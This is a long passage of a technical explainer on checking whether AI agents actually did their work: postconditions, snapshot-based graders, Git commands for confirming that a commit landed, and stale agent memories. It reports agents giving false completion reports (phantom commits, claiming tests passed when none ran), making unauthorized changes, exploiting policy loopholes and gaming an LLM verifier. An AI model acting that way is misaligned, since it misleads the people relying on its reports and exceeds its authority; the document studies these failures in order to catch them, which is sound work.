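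Cao and colleagues found all this after the runs had ended, so their results support reading the transcript as well as checking the outcome. They don't show that anyone has to read it live, unless the aim is to stop the payment. Bai and colleagues also score the steps in their robot tests afterwards. In their Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a robot that makes an illegal move fails even if the finished tower is perfect.

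### Borderline cases

Many common checks don't fit neatly into either checking during the work or checking after it. To sort them, it helps to ask whether the worker agent has declared the work finished and whether the check reads the state that will remain.

A test that the agent runs is an in-flight check, because the agent can still respond to the result and change the code afterwards. *Verify*, a guide page for developers who use coding agents, advises having the agent supply evidence, such as test output or a screenshot, instead of a bare claim. That makes the claim easier to check, but the output describes the code only as it was when the test ran. The agent in Meiklejohn's log, for example, cited real output from an old test run on another branch.

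A *stop hook* is a script that runs when the agent tries to stop and sends it back to work if a test fails. Each run is a post-hoc check because the agent has already declared itself finished. This is similar to the copying program's final check and retry. However, the hook checks only what the script reads, so if the script reads the working folder on the agent's machine, the hook can pass while the repair remains uncommitted.

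The same reasoning applies to a grader that sends work back for revision. Its check is post-hoc if the agent has submitted the work as finished, even if there are several rounds, and in-flight if the grader comments on drafts. *Verify* also describes a Claude Code setting in which a separate evaluator tests a condition after each of the agent's moves, and the agent continues until the condition holds. These checks are in-flight because the evaluator doesn't wait for the agent to say it has finished.

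Many teams have a server that runs automated tests on each commit it receives. These tests are an in-flight check if the agent waits for the results and fixes whatever fails, and a post-hoc check if it has already reported "fixed, committed and pushed". In both cases they run on the code the server received, so a test of the login page can reveal that a repair never left the agent's machine. Some servers block a change from the main branch until the tests pass, while others test main after the change is already there.

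Checking a memory just before using it is both a post-hoc check and an in-flight check. Suppose that in March, a later session finds the note about Redis and looks at the project before relying on it. This check comes months after the note was written but before the current session runs the tests, so it can still prevent a mistake. Because it uses the project's state in March, the check alone can't show whether a false note was wrong from the start or has since gone stale.

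## Stating what counts as done

A postcondition has to be plainly true or false of the files and databases the agent left behind. "Fix the login bug" is too vague, because two people could read the same repaired code and disagree about whether the bug counts as fixed. A much better postcondition is "On the main branch, the login page refuses an empty password, refuses a missing one, and admits a user with the right one", because it specifies which branch to check and how the login page should behave.

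A postcondition contains details that the original instruction may not, so an agent can fail over something it was never told. Anthropic describes tasks in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line jobs, where the agent had to write a script but wasn't told where to save it, even though the tests checked a particular location. The evaluation group METR had tasks that instructed agents to reach a certain score, but the grader required them to exceed it, so models that followed the instruction did worse than models that ignored it. Anthropic recommends that the task description make clear everything the grader checks, and that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on a result. It also suggests writing a reference solution, a known correct result that passes every check, to show that the task is possible and the grader works.

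### Three conditions instead of one

Sometimes an agent should do nothing. Suppose a manager asks it to update a customer's address only if nobody has edited the record since that morning. If a colleague edited the record at noon, the agent should leave the address alone, but a check for the new address would then fail.

Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, handles such cases with three predicates, which are conditions that come out true or false. Here s is the final state and ξ is the record of the run:

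- φ(s), the requested state: the change the user asked for is there.
- α(s, ξ), an acceptable ending: the rules of the task allow the run to end this way.
- ψ(ξ), safety: the run did nothing forbidden along the way.

A run reaches its goal if φ is true, and it is correct if α and ψ are both true. The agent that leaves the address alone misses the goal but is correct. An agent that overwrites the colleague's edit reaches the goal but is incorrect. An agent that pays a refund twice is also incorrect, though it reaches the goal because the refund the customer wanted exists.

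Wang's test software logs in the record ξ both the transcript and what happens inside the simulated services, including events the agent never learns about.

### The lost reply

Suppose an agent asks a payment service to refund $54. The service makes the refund, but the network loses its reply, so the agent gets only a timeout. In another run, the request fails before any money moves, and the agent gets the same timeout. Retrying would refund the customer twice in the first run but is needed in the second.

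Wang argues that better reasoning can't solve this:

1. Call the two histories h (the refund went through) and h′ (it didn't). The agent observes the same thing in both, or Γ(h) = Γ(h′), where Γ stands for what the tools reveal.
2. No next step is safe in both. If A(h) is the set of safe steps after h, then A(h) ∩ A(h′) = ∅.
3. An agent can choose only on the basis of what it observes, so it chooses the same way in both histories.
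4. Whatever it chooses is therefore unsafe in at least one of them.

Choosing at random doesn't help, because an agent that takes a safe step with probability p after h can take one with probability at most 1 − p after h′. A stronger model also has to guess, though it may guess better, perhaps because it knows that this service's timeouts usually follow a successful payment.

The second step of the argument holds only if the agent cannot look. If it has a tool that lists the refunds on an order, looking first is safe in both histories, and this state check shows which one it is in. Someone who checks the work afterward also needs the payment records to find out whether the money moved, because the transcript contains only the timeout.

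Another solution is to give each request an identifier and have the service ignore repeats. The agent can then safely try again without knowing whether the first request succeeded. In Wang's lost-reply tests, protections of this kind reduced duplicate actions by 56.9 percentage points.

A state check can mislead an agent. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) reports that agents became more reliable when they checked the state before retrying, but that this depends on the quality of the check. The paper leaves for later work the problem of eventual consistency, which means that some services take a while to show a change everywhere. An agent that checks too soon for a refund it has already issued may not find it and issue a second one. The paper suggests that an agent in doubt could wait and check again, or ask a person.

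### What the check changed in practice

Wang measured the effect of such checks by running agents in matched pairs. Both runs in a pair had the same task, starting state, model and planted fault, but only one gave the agent a way to verify the postcondition. The fault was a false reply, which reported success when the change hadn't happened or failure when it had. Wang then compared the agent's final claim with the actual state.

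Verification reduced incorrect final claims by 27.8 percentage points across 144 pairs (95% interval 18.1 to 37.5). The reduction was 47.9 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 35.4 for Qwen 3.7 Plus and zero for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the average is a poor prediction for any one model. GPT-5.6 Sol could also use the evidence, but it reported cautiously enough to avoid these false claims without it. A cautious report such as "I couldn't confirm the refund" avoids a false claim, but someone still has to check whether the customer got the money.

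In a smaller test of 27 pairs, where only part of a change had gone through and the reply overstated it, verification reduced incorrect claims by 51.9 percentage points. Wang planted these faults, mostly in simulated services, so the results show how much a check helps when a reply is false, not how often replies are false.

### How much a postcondition demands

"The refund is done" could mean several things. In this table, each row adds a requirement to the ones above it:

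| Postcondition | For a refund | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The service accepted the request | The service replied "accepted" | It never made the refund |
| The effect exists | The order has a refund on it | The bank reverses it overnight |
| The effect persists | The refund is still there the next day | It is for the wrong amount |
| The content is right | The amount, order and card match the request | A colleague issued it |
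| This agent caused it | The refund appeared during the run, through the agent's account | The agent also canceled another order |
| Nothing else changed | Every other record is as it was | The agent misled the customer in the conversation |

A postcondition can easily be weaker than its writer intended. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from CVE-Bench, a set of tests in which agents attack deliberately vulnerable websites. One attack makes a database pause, and the grader checked for it by looking for the pause command in the database's log. But the command could appear in the log without the database executing it. This mistake inflated the measured performance by 32.5%.

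Not everyone needs the strongest definition of done. A customer wants the right amount refunded to the right card and doesn't care who sent it. A company deciding whether to trust the agent with more refunds also needs to know that the agent did the work and left other orders alone.

### Why the check needs a "before"

The final database can show that a refund exists and that its amount is right, but not that the agent issued it. If a colleague issued the refund before the agent started, the agent could do nothing and report a refund, and the database would look the same as if the agent had done the work. The final database also can't show whether the agent deleted a missing order or the order never existed. Answering either question requires a snapshot, a copy of the state from before the run.

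*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) grades agents using this comparison. Its 224 tasks use working replicas of office services such as Slack and Google Calendar. A program copies the database tables before and after each run and sorts the differences into added, deleted and changed records. Each requirement specifies a kind of difference, a type of record, the values it must have and how many to expect. In the refund example, a requirement might be "one refund added, for this order, for $54", which a duplicate refund would fail.

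Their grader also has a *closed-world* rule, which means the task fails if there is any difference that the requirements don't explain. The only exceptions are fields the task's designers have listed as ignorable, such as the time of the last update.

Comparing snapshots shows what changed during the run, but not who changed it. Pysklo and colleagues give every run its own copy of the services, so only the agent can have made the changes. In a company's live database, where people and other programs also write, the checker would also need a log of who made each change.

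The snapshot also has to be complete. While preparing *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), which measures the damage agents do to databases, the researchers found that their software silently cut off results at 100 rows for any query without an explicit limit, so they would have missed damage further down a table. The paper also has a label for runs in which the agent said it was refusing the task but changed data anyway.

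In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026), the researchers took the good precaution of damaging each type of database on purpose before the experiment to confirm that their comparison would detect the damage. They compared permissions and settings as well as data, since an agent can leave every record intact while giving someone access they shouldn't have.

Checking that nothing else changed also requires deciding what the user's request permits. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests this with 201 email, calendar and support-ticket tasks, each with a goal and a separate list of authorized changes. If a user asks the agent to cancel one meeting in a weekly series and it cancels the whole series, it has met the goal but exceeded its authority.

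Eleven models met the goal in 89.2% of runs, and 12.8% of the successful runs also contained an unauthorized change. Most of these came from the 45 ambiguous tasks, such as a request to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when two emails match. The agent should ask which one the user means, so these tasks authorize no changes and have no goal conditions to fail. A run in which the agent changes anything therefore counts as both a success and a violation. On the 156 unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs contained an unauthorized change, which is a better estimate of how often an agent does what the user asked and then something extra.

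### Final states and individual writes

A grader can compare only the end result with the right one, or examine each change the agent made on the way. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) takes the first approach in its customer-service tests, which require the final database to be identical to a single correct one. In one task, a customer returning a water bottle also asks how much two options would save. The agent can look up anything and hold the conversation in any order. But its only change to the database must be the return of that bottle, refunded to the right card, and its messages must contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

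*A Matter of TASTE* (2026) explains that the correct database is the one a reference sequence of tool calls produces. This database contains the starting records plus the permitted changes, so it serves as a snapshot. Pysklo and colleagues say that tau-bench ignores changes to unrelated records, but requiring the agent's database to match the correct one exactly would catch them. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) makes a similar comparison for 507 business cases and lists the fields that differ, which exposes errors such as a duplicate support ticket.

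Yao and colleagues acknowledge that this check can pass a corrupt success of the kind Cao and colleagues found, such as a return that the agent processed without the customer's confirmation.

Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *GAIA2*, check every write, meaning every action that changes something. Their tasks take place on a simulated phone with apps for email, calendars, taxis and so on. For each task, people write down the smallest set of writes that would complete it and note which ones depend on others. A program, the verifier, then grades the run as follows:

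1. It counts how often the agent used each writing tool. The counts must match the reference.
2. It pairs each reference write with one of the agent's. Details such as an email's identifier must match exactly, while a language model judges whether free text, such as the body of a message, is equivalent.
3. It confirms that each write came after the ones it depends on.
4. If the task sets a time, it checks that the agent acted between 5 seconds early and 25 seconds late.
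5. It passes the run only if every reference write has a partner.

The agent can read any amount without penalty. On 450 runs graded by hand, the verifier agreed with the human graders 98% of the time, and 99% of its passes were correct. For a language model judging alone, the figures were 72% and 53%.

The language model inside the verifier is still a weak point. When Froger and colleagues used an early version to train an agent, the agent learned to fill its answers with increasingly complex code, which led the model to accept wrong ones. Adding a check on the style of the answers stopped this.

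Checking each write can distinguish an agent that gets a calendar entry right the first time from one that puts it in the wrong place and then corrects it, even though the final calendar is the same. Froger and colleagues consider this difference useful for safety. It would matter, for example, if guests had already gone to the wrong address because of the wrong entry.

The drawback is that the verifier accepts only one set of writes as correct. It fails an agent that sends a message through the Messages app when the reference used Chats. Comparing final states would also fail that agent, because the message is in a different app. But if an agent updates a contact's phone number and email address in two writes where the reference used one, the final states match and only the write-by-write check fails it.

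Matching writes also works best in a simulation, where a recorded write reliably takes effect. With a live service, someone still has to read the state to confirm that the write took effect.

### When the postcondition is already true

Some tau-bench customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The correct final database is then the same as the starting one, so an agent that does nothing passes. Zhu and colleagues found that such tasks made up 38% of the airline set and 6% of the retail set. On the airline tasks, an agent that did nothing scored higher than one running GPT-4o, which scored about 35%.

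The state check is correct, since the airline's records are as they should be after these runs, but it can't distinguish an agent that understood the policy from one that never started. Wang's acceptance condition could distinguish them because it depends on the record of the run as well as the final state. It could require the agent to look up the ticket and tell the customer why the change is impossible.

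Running the check before the agent begins is a simple precaution. SWE-bench Verified similarly includes tests that fail on the unrepaired code. If the empty-password test already passes on the old login page, either the test is faulty or somebody has fixed the bug. An agent that finds the bug already fixed should say so and change nothing.

### When there are several right answers

Yao and colleagues avoid this problem by rewriting the simulated customer's instructions until only one outcome is possible. They ran each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and examined those with low success rates, because their instructions might be ambiguous. Real customers give less precise instructions. For a task that allows several results, Zhu and colleagues recommend that the grader recognize every state a successful run could reach.

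If there are too many acceptable results to list, the postcondition can describe a property of the result instead. For example, any repair that makes the login page refuse an empty password could pass, however the agent wrote it. The property should be neither too strict nor too loose. In CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of published research, a grader with the reference answer 96.124991… rejected 96.12. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95% after Anthropic fixed this and other faults and gave the agent a less restrictive setup. A check that accepted any refund from $50 to $60 would be too loose, because it would pass many wrong amounts along with the correct $54.

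### When the agent finds a better solution

The policy for the airline tasks in tau2-bench forbids changes to basic economy flights. Claude Opus 4.5 got around this either by canceling the booking and making a new one, or by upgrading the customer to a higher cabin, where changes are allowed, and then changing the flight. These runs failed because the grading required a refusal.

Anthropic's guide to evals says that the model found a better solution for the user. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 gives a more mixed assessment because the policy was designed to prevent this outcome. The customer gets the flight they wanted, but the airline's restriction, which it presumably has for a reason, has no effect. Whether the solution is better depends on whose aims the postcondition is meant to capture.

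Even the designers of these tests haven't always treated such a workaround as a failure. In an example Yao and colleagues give for the original tau-bench, the agent is supposed to refuse to change a basic economy flight and then offer to cancel and rebook.

Anthropic fixed the loopholes and several other faults in the airline tasks, and Opus 4.5's score rose from 70.1% to 87.8%. Anthropic also found that the model stopped using the loopholes when the policy said explicitly that it was meant to prevent customers from changing the flight by any route. That wording forbids an outcome instead of a single action, which gives a grader something to check and an agent a rule it can follow.

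## Checking whether a commit landed

The login bug's postcondition starts with "On the main branch", but a report of "committed and pushed" doesn't show that the change is on that branch. A commit has *landed* when its change is on the intended branch. Developers also say "it landed" to mean that the commit exists, that the server has received it, or that the live website is running it. Each of these meanings needs its own check, and some of the obvious checks give wrong answers in ordinary situations.

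### What Git stores

Git names each item in its database with a *hash*, usually a string of 40 characters, which it computes from the item's content. As Git's documentation explains, a commit holds a reference to a snapshot of the files, the hashes of the commits directly before it (its parents), the author and committer, the time, and a message. If any of these changes, so does the hash. Most of the trouble with checking commits arises because the same edit gets a different hash if someone commits it again a minute later or on top of a different parent.

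A branch is a named pointer to one commit, and Git moves the pointer forward when someone adds a new commit to the branch. A commit is on a branch if you can reach it by starting at the pointer and following the parent links back.

Each developer has a full copy of the *repository*, which is the project and its history, and so does the server. A developer's machine also records where each of the server's branches was when the machine last connected. Git's *Remote Branches* compares these records to bookmarks. Git usually calls the server "origin", so `main` is the developer's own branch and `origin/main` is the bookmark for the server's `main`.

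Suppose that the latest commit on main is B when the agent starts on the login bug. The team doesn't let anyone push directly to main, so the agent creates a branch called fix-login. It commits the repair as F and two password tests as G. Meanwhile, a colleague adds C to main. (The letters stand for hashes.)

```
A --- B --- C          main
       \
        F --- G        fix-login
```

The agent pushes fix-login to GitHub's server and opens a *pull request*, a proposal to merge one branch into another. Then it reports, "fixed, committed and pushed".

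### Six meanings and their checks

This table lists one check for each possible meaning of "it landed". An exit status is a number that a command returns when it finishes, and `gh` is GitHub's command-line program.

| Meaning | Check | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commit exists | `git cat-file -e G` | Exit status 0 | Any other status |
| It is on the intended branch | `git merge-base --is-ancestor G fix-login` | Exit status 0 | Exit status 1 |
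| The server has it | `git ls-remote origin refs/heads/fix-login` | G's hash | No output, or a different hash |
| It is merged into main | `git fetch origin`, then `git merge-base --is-ancestor G origin/main` | Exit status 0 | Exit status 1 |
| The tests passed on it | `gh api repos/OWNER/REPO/commits/G/check-runs` | The expected tests, all with the conclusion "success" | A failed or unfinished test, or an empty list |
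| The live website includes it | `git merge-base --is-ancestor G D`, where D is the commit behind the live version | Exit status 0 | Exit status 1 |

At this point the commit passes the first three checks but fails the fourth, because following the parent links back from C leads to B and A but never to F or G, so main still has the bug even though the agent's report is true.

None of these commands changes anything on the server or in the project's working files, though `git fetch` downloads new commits and moves the bookmarks.

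According to Git's manual, the ancestry check `git merge-base --is-ancestor` returns 0 for yes, 1 for no and some other number for an error. A script that treats every number except 0 as "no" would report a mistyped hash as an unmerged commit, and someone might then merge the same work again.

### Commits that never existed

Agents sometimes report commits that nobody can find. Explyt, a company that sells a coding agent, collected several such cases from public bug reports. In April 2026, a user reported that OpenAI's Codex, acting as a code reviewer on GitHub, said it had made a commit and opened a follow-up pull request. The user downloaded the latest history but could not find the hashes on any branch or in any local database. Codex said it had opened the pull request with a tool called make_pr, which was not among the reviewer's documented tools. A user on OpenAI's forum described a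 similar case in *Codex stopped generating code in PR*, where Codex said it had used make_pr but nothing had reached the branch.

In another of Explyt's cases, from May 2026, Claude Code printed the commit, push and merge commands as ordinary text. The software around the model never received them as tool calls, so it ran none of them. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a developer's account of trying small open-weight models on real coding work, mentions models that described a shell command instead of running it, but gives no rate.

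In *Antigravity bug*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity described a session whose output ended with a report that all tests had passed. The user found none of the claimed file changes on disk and no new commits. The user also checked the reflog, Git's local record of where its branches have pointed, and found no sign of a commit that had been made and then undone.

These individual complaints show that phantom commits happen, but not how often. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) suggests that they make up a small share of false claims. It sorted 339 claims from unfaithful reports by type. Only 13 (3.8%) were wrong about whether or when an action had happened or what it had changed, while 235 (69.3%) overstated how far the task had succeeded. In one report, the agent had created and committed the files but misstated how many there were.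 Exaggerated descriptions of real commits therefore look more common than phantom commits, and checking that the commit exists won't catch them.

`git cat-file -e` is a quick way to catch an invented hash, but it has two limitations. First, Git's manual describes it as a test for any valid object, so it returns 0 for a stored file as well as for a commit. `git cat-file -t` prints the object's type. Second, it searches only the local database. A commit that an agent made on another machine will seem to be missing until someone fetches it, and a commit on the agent's own machine will pass there even if the push failed.

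An agent can also make the opposite mistake in its report. Explyt describes a Codex session in which the agent committed its files correctly and then listed them as uncommitted. A developer who believed the list might waste some time, but wouldn't leave the login page open.

### An out-of-date copy of the server's branch

Suppose the developer last fetched from the server on Monday, and a colleague merges the pull request on Tuesday. If the developer runs the ancestry check on Wednesday without fetching first, the check compares G with Monday's `origin/main` and returns 1, even though the fix has landed.

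The opposite error is worse. If the fix was on main on Monday and somebody overwrote the branch on Tuesday, Monday's bookmark still leads to G, so the check returns 0 on Wednesday even though the server's main branch no longer has the fix.

Git's own summaries have the same weakness. `git branch -vv` shows how many commits a local branch is ahead of or behind the server's, but these numbers date from the last fetch, so an agent could honestly report "ahead 0, behind 0" and be wrong.

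`git ls-remote` avoids this by querying the server directly. It is also a good way for an agent to check whether a push that timed out went through before retrying it. But it shows only the commit that each branch points to now. If a colleague has added a commit on top of G, the output will show that commit's hash, even though G is still on the branch. Fetching and then running the ancestry check against `origin/fix-login` would show whether the branch contains G.

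Empty output can also mislead, because the server may never have received fix-login, or someone may have deleted the branch after merging it, as is common. Deleting a branch removes only the pointer, and the server generally keeps the commits until it next clears out unused data.

### When merging changes the hash

GitHub's *Pull request merges* describes three ways to merge a pull request, and only an ordinary merge keeps the agent's commits, F and G, as they are. It adds them to main, along with a new commit that joins the two lines of history. *Squash and merge* combines F and G into one new commit, S. *Rebase and merge* copies them onto the end of main as two new commits, F′ and G′.

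After a squash or a rebase, G is not on main, so the ancestry check returns 1 even though main has the login page repair. A program that relied on this check would mark every squashed pull request as a failure. GitHub lists losing the original hashes as a disadvantage of squashing, since some Git commands depend on them. GitHub's rebase always creates new hashes, even when main hasn't moved since the agent started and Git's own rebase command would leave the committer information unchanged.

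The simplest remedy is to ask GitHub which commit the merge produced. If the pull request is number 12, this command returns its state, the branch it went into and the resulting commit:

`gh pr view 12 --json state,baseRefName,mergeCommit`

The developer can then run the ancestry check on S instead of G. The target branch matters because a pull request can be "merged" into a branch other than main, such as one for the next release or one with another agent's unfinished work.

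A pull request marked "merged" also may not have satisfied the protection rules that many teams set for main, such as requiring that tests pass or that a colleague approves. If the same commits reach main by another route, GitHub marks the pull request as merged anyway. GitHub calls this an indirect merge and says it is uncommon.

An agent may also keep working after the merge. If it adds commit H to fix-login on Wednesday, the pull request still shows as merged, but H is only on fix-login. The developer has to check that the merge included the last commit the agent reported.

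### Comparing the changes themselves

If there is no record of the merge, Git can look for the same edit under a different hash. `git cherry origin/main fix-login` takes each commit that is on fix-login but not on main and looks for an equivalent on main. It prints a minus sign next to the commit if it finds one and a plus sign if it doesn't. In an example from Git's documentation, a maintainer has copied two of a contributor's three commits to the main branch. The command marks those two with a minus, even though the copies have new hashes, and the third with a plus.

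The comparison uses a *patch ID*, a fingerprint that Git computes from the edit instead of the whole commit. The patch ID ignores line numbers, so an edit still matches if it has moved down the file. According to Git's manual, two patches with the same ID are "almost guaranteed" to be the same.

For the agent's two commits, the results depend on how the colleague merged them:

| Merge method | New on main | Ancestry check on G | `git cherry` |
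|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary merge | F, G and a merge commit | Passes | Prints nothing |
| Squash | S | Fails | Plus for F and G |
| Rebase | F′ and G′ | Fails | Minus for F and G |

So patch comparison solves the problem for rebased commits but not for squashed ones, unless the branch had just one commit. S contains the repair and the tests together, so it matches neither F nor G. The developer can get around this by fingerprinting the whole branch as a single edit and comparing it with S:

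```
git diff B G | git patch-id --stable
git show S | git patch-id --stable
```

If the first string in each line of output is the same, S makes the same edit as F and G combined.

A mismatch is weaker evidence. The fingerprint covers each edit and a few unchanged lines around it, so it changes if C modified a neighboring line or if the colleague had to adjust the fix to resolve a conflict. In both cases, the fix might still be on main and working.

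A match can occasionally mislead too, because the comparison ignores whitespace by default. In Python, the spaces at the start of a line determine which lines belong to an "if". If someone copied the repair by hand and indented the line that refuses the login too little, that line would no longer be inside the check for empty passwords. The page would then refuse everyone, but the patch ID would be the same. The `--verbatim` option makes `git patch-id` include whitespace.

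### When someone has undone the change

Suppose the colleague merges the fix as S and then finds that it breaks the password-reset page. To undo it quickly, the colleague makes a *revert*, a new commit that applies the opposite edit:

```
A --- B --- C --- S --- R          main
```

The login page lets people in without a password again, but S is still on main. The revert added R after S and removed nothing from the history, so the ancestry check on S returns 0. GitHub still lists the pull request as merged. Patch comparison also gives the wrong result, because it still finds S, which makes the same edit as the agent's branch.

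A bad merge can also undo a fix without a revert. If F and C change the same lines, whoever merges them has to choose between the two versions. If they choose C's version, F stays in the history but its repair is missing from the files.

Searching the history for reverts is useful but not conclusive. Git's standard revert message includes the hash of the commit it undoes, but someone can also undo a fix by editing the file and committing the change with any message. And if a later commit restores the fix, anyone who stops searching at the revert will wrongly conclude that the fix is gone.

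To find out whether the change is there now, the developer has to look at the current files. `git show origin/main:login.py` prints the login code on the bookmarked main branch. `git diff G origin/main -- login.py` compares it with the agent's version, and no output means the two are identical. Somebody has to read any output, because it might show a revert or a harmless edit elsewhere in the file. Running the password tests on the latest version of main is better, since they test the behavior the developer asked for.

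### A commit page with no branch behind it

An agent may back up its report with a link to the commit on GitHub. A working link under the team's repository doesn't prove that the commit landed there, because GitHub can also show commits under that repository that belong to a *fork*, a copy of the repository under another account. An agent without permission to push to the team's repository might well work in a fork.

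GitHub displays a notice on the page of a commit that isn't on any branch in the repository. For example, the page for a commit by the developer DeHamer has a notice that the commit "does not belong to any branch on this repository" and may come from a fork. The same notice would also apply to a commit whose branch someone has deleted.

The banner isn't fully reliable. In the GitHub forum question *This commit does not belong to any branch on this repository*, vasild reported seeing it on commits that were on the master branch of well-known projects, including Bitcoin. The only person who replied did not see the warnings. Fetching the team's branches and running the ancestry check is more reliable than looking at the web page.

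An ordinary new clone, or copy, of the team's repository includes the commits on the server's branches, but not a commit that exists only in a fork or on the agent's machine. Even `git cat-file -e`, when run in a new clone, therefore checks whether the server has the commit.

### Empty commits and wrong files

A commit can be on the right branch and contain nothing. Git allows this if the person or agent asks for it with the option `--allow-empty`. An empty commit has a hash, an author and a message such as "Fix login with empty password", so it passes every check of existence and ancestry. (Rebase and merge is an exception, because GitHub drops commits that were empty from the start.)

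The branch can also be empty. In *My AI Agent Said It Was Done. It Hadn't Done Anything*, a developer resumed a task after the agent hit its turn limit. The resumed run reported success, but a code review found no work on the branch. The developer's setup tells agents not to commit until the tests pass, which is sensible but can leave an interrupted run with no commits.

Comparing the result with a snapshot from before the work reveals both problems. Here the snapshot is commit B, and `git diff --stat B G` lists the files that differ and how many lines changed in each. The developer expects to see the login code and a test file. If only the test file appears, the agent committed its tests without the repair. Dozens of unrelated files are a reason to investigate before anyone merges.

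In *AI coding agents lie about their work. Outcome-based verification catches it*, Kinnard describes a tool that does this automatically. It compares each agent's branch with the recorded starting commit and fails the work if no file has changed. It also builds the program, runs the tests and looks for the files it expects. It treats the agent's own account of its work only as supplementary evidence. A reader pointed out that an agent could pass all these checks with code that does nothing, and Kinnard agreed. For example, adding a function that is never called would change a file without breaking the build or any existing test.

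`git status --short` lists the files the agent left out of its commits, including both files with uncommitted changes and new files that Git isn't tracking yet. Aident's *Claude Code Says Edit Succeeded but Git Diff Is Empty?* points out that plain `git diff` omits those new files, so a new test file could be missing from both the commit and the diff. If `git status --short` prints nothing, nothing is waiting to be committed, which can mean that the agent committed all its work or that it did nothing.

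The command has to run in the right folder. A Git repository can have several working folders, called worktrees, and agents that work in parallel often get one each. The repair could be uncommitted in one worktree while another is clean.

*Failure as a Process* (2026) examines a run in which a GPT-5 agent tried to move into a repository at its second step. The command failed without an error message, and the agent built an entire website outside the repository. It discovered this only at step 23, when it tried to stage the files for a commit and Git returned the error "not a git repository". In that folder, `git status --short` prints nothing to standard output, so a script that checks only that output might record the work as fully committed. The script should also check the exit status.

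### Tests on the right commit, and the live website

GitHub stores test results under each commit's hash, and a squash creates a new commit that hasn't been tested yet. The agent's tests may have passed on G, but S combines the repair with the colleague's C. If C renamed a function that the repair calls, C and G could each pass their tests while S fails. The developer should look up the results for S, or for whatever commit main points to now.

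A script that only checks for failures might wrongly treat an empty list of test results as a pass. The tests may still have run, though, because some testing services report to GitHub through an older system called commit statuses, which has a separate list.

Even when a test command reports success, it may not have run any tests. Explyt describes a case from April 2026 in which GitHub's Copilot agent asked a program called ctest to run a test by a name that matched no tests. ctest ran nothing and returned exit status 0, and the agent told the user that all the tests had passed. The maintainers of the tool that connected Copilot to ctest then fixed the problem. A useful result therefore includes the number of tests that ran and, for the login bug, the names of the two password tests.

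If the team records which commit each release of the live website comes from, the developer can check whether S is an ancestor of that commit. As before, this check doesn't detect reverts. It also depends on an accurate record, and a website that runs on several servers may have the new version on only some of them. Trying to log in to a test account with an empty password is a more direct check, though it tests only the server that responds.

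### A short sequence

For a fix that should reach main through a pull request, a developer can do the following from a separate clone:

1. Before the agent starts, record the hash of the latest commit on main (B).
2. When the agent reports that it has finished, fetch its branch and run `git diff --stat B G`. The right files should have changed, and no others.
3. After the merge, ask GitHub for the pull request's state, its target branch and the resulting commit (S). The target should be main.
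4. Run `git fetch origin`, then `git merge-base --is-ancestor S origin/main`. The exit status should be 0.
5. Run the two password tests and the older tests on `origin/main`, and confirm that the number of tests is what it should be.

If the work fails at step 2 or 3, the checks for existence, uncommitted files and the server's branches show how far it got. A team that pushes directly to main can skip step 3 and use the agent's own commit in step 4.

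Step 5 matters most because it is the only step that would reveal a revert, though the tests may not cover, for example, a password made up entirely of spaces. The sequence doesn't establish that the live website has the fix or that the agent followed the rules while making it, and a colleague could still revert the fix an hour later.

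## Checking whether a stored memory is still true

Suppose the agent finds the login fix on main and stores the memory "main has the login fix". An hour later, a colleague reverts the fix. The memory is now false, but its text hasn't changed, so the agent will read it in the next session as if the fix were still there.

It is safer to treat a memory as a claim with a date. If an agent wrote "the tests need Redis" on January 12, the memory is evidence about the tests on that date, but it alone isn't enough to establish whether they still need Redis in March.

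*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) tests agents on this problem with a simulated archive. In one example, an agent making a decision on day 79 has a memory that comes from a record of day 31. In one version of the test, a newer record replaces the old one on day 68, and in the other, nothing does. The stored memory is identical in both versions and correctly linked to the original record, so the agent has to look in the archive to tell them apart.

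Claude Code's timestamp shows when the agent last wrote the file, which may not be when anyone last checked the fact. If an agent rewords the Redis note in March without running the tests, an observation from January gets a March date. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) recommends counting a memory's age from when it was last verified.

### Four faults

A memory can mislead a later session in four ways, and each calls for a different check:

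| Fault | In the Redis example | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| False when written | The tests never needed Redis and had failed for another reason | Run January's version of the tests without Redis |
| True then, false now (stale) | A colleague replaced Redis in February | Run today's tests without Redis, then January's |
| True on one branch only | The tests need Redis on a branch that the team never merged | Run the tests on the branch now in use |
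| True but irrelevant | The tests need Redis, but the agent is fixing a typo in the manual | Compare the memory with the task |

Branches cause trouble because a memory usually lasts longer than the branch it came from. In GitHub's example, an agent notices a logging convention on a branch, and the team later changes or abandons that branch. According to Anthropic, all the working folders of a repository share one memory folder in Claude Code, so a session on main can read a note from an experiment on another branch. Including the branch's name in the note would help.

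An irrelevant memory takes up space in the prompt, and an agent may apply it where it doesn't belong. For example, an agent could install Redis on the live website's server because of a note that was only about the tests.

### Revision and update

Long before language models had memories, computer scientists studied the difference between a belief that was always wrong and one that has gone out of date. Katsuno and Mendelzon named the two kinds of correction in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992). *Revision* incorporates new information about a world that has not changed, while *update* brings beliefs into line with changes in the world. Their example of an update is a database instruction to increase Joe's salary by 5%. Fixing a typing error in Joe's salary would be a revision.

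Other researchers had already proposed rules for revision, one of which is that the new fact must follow from the revised beliefs. Katsuno and Mendelzon showed that these rules need drastic changes before they can describe updates. To see why, suppose an agent knows that the tests need exactly one of two database programs, Redis (R) or PostgreSQL (P). It therefore considers two situations possible, R ∧ ¬P and ¬R ∧ P. Then it learns that R is true.

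- If it learned this by reading the existing tests, it should revise. Only R ∧ ¬P fits the new fact, so the agent can conclude that the tests don't need PostgreSQL.
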